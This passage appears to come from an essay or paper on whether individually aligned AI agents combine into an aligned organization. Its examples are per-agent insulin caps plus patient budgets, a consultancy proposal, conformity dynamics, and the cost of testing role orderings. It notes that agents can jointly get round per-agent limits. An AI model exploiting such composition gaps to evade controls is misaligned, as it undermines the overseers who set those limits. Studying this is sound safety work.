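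For some conditions, it is easy to tell whether aligned parts make an aligned whole. Suppose every agent in a hospital refuses to approve more than 10 units of insulin at a time, whatever it reads. Then no message from another agent can make one of them approve 11 units at once. Two agents could still approve 10 units each for the same patient, but because doses add up, the hospital can prevent this with a budget for each patient. The same reasoning applies to quantilized actions, and to leakage if somebody can bound *D*.

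The failures in the consultancy are more like the competing adverts. The intern's web search and the analyst's projections may each be harmless, and adding up scores for them would not give the proposal's ethics score. But Dwork and Ilvento's result is a theorem, whereas Opus 4.5 nearly removed the gap in two of three settings. Conformity fits neither pattern. De Marzo and colleagues can predict what a group will do from *β* and *h*, but there is no equivalent of a privacy budget that is gradually used up. A small change in either number can determine whether a group recovers or stays stuck.

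Without a rule for combining agents, a company has to test the organization it intends to run and retest it when the arrangement changes. Bajaj and colleagues could try all 24 orders of four roles, but ten roles have more than 3.6 million possible orders.
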